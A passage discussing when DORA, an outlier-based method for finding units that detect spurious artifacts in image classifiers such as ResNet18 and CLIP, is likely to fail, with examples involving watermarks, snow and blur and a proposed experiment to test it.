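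Several units that detect the same artifact can make each other look normal. If seven text detectors are close together and the algorithm compares each unit with its six nearest neighbours, it compares each text detector only with the other six. Bykov and colleagues similarly state that DORA may fail when an artifact affects many units.

An artifact can make units look more alike. In a comparison using real images, the distance between ResNet18's output units for "broom" and "safe" was surprisingly small. Both units responded strongly to pictures with watermarks. A search for outliers would miss this pair, but a person looking for unexpected similarities could find it.

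The assumption is weakest for artifacts that are ordinary features used as evidence for the wrong class. Detecting snow is useful to a network trained on ImageNet because it helps the network recognise ski slopes and snowploughs, so a snow unit would have many similar neighbours. The fault is that the network also counts snow as evidence for "husky". This depends on the connection between the unit and the class, which DORA doesn't examine. Concept circuits do examine such connections, but they need pictures.

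Some artifacts may have no single unit that detects them. In Linhardt and colleagues' digit experiment, blur and colour shifts changed the activations of many neurons, so there may be no single blur detector for DORA to find. In CLIP, one unit can respond to several things, such as a picture of a pizza and the written word "pizza", and a synthetic image might show only one of them.

The assumption is therefore plausible for text watermarks in a network trained on photographs, where DORA has had its clearest successes, but doubtful for backgrounds, lighting and image quality. To test it directly, an investigator could plant each kind of artifact in a separate training set, confirm that the resulting network relies on it, and record how high DORA ranks the units that respond to it most. If the units for watermarks ranked near the top and those for backgrounds didn't, investigators could expect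 DORA to miss background artifacts.
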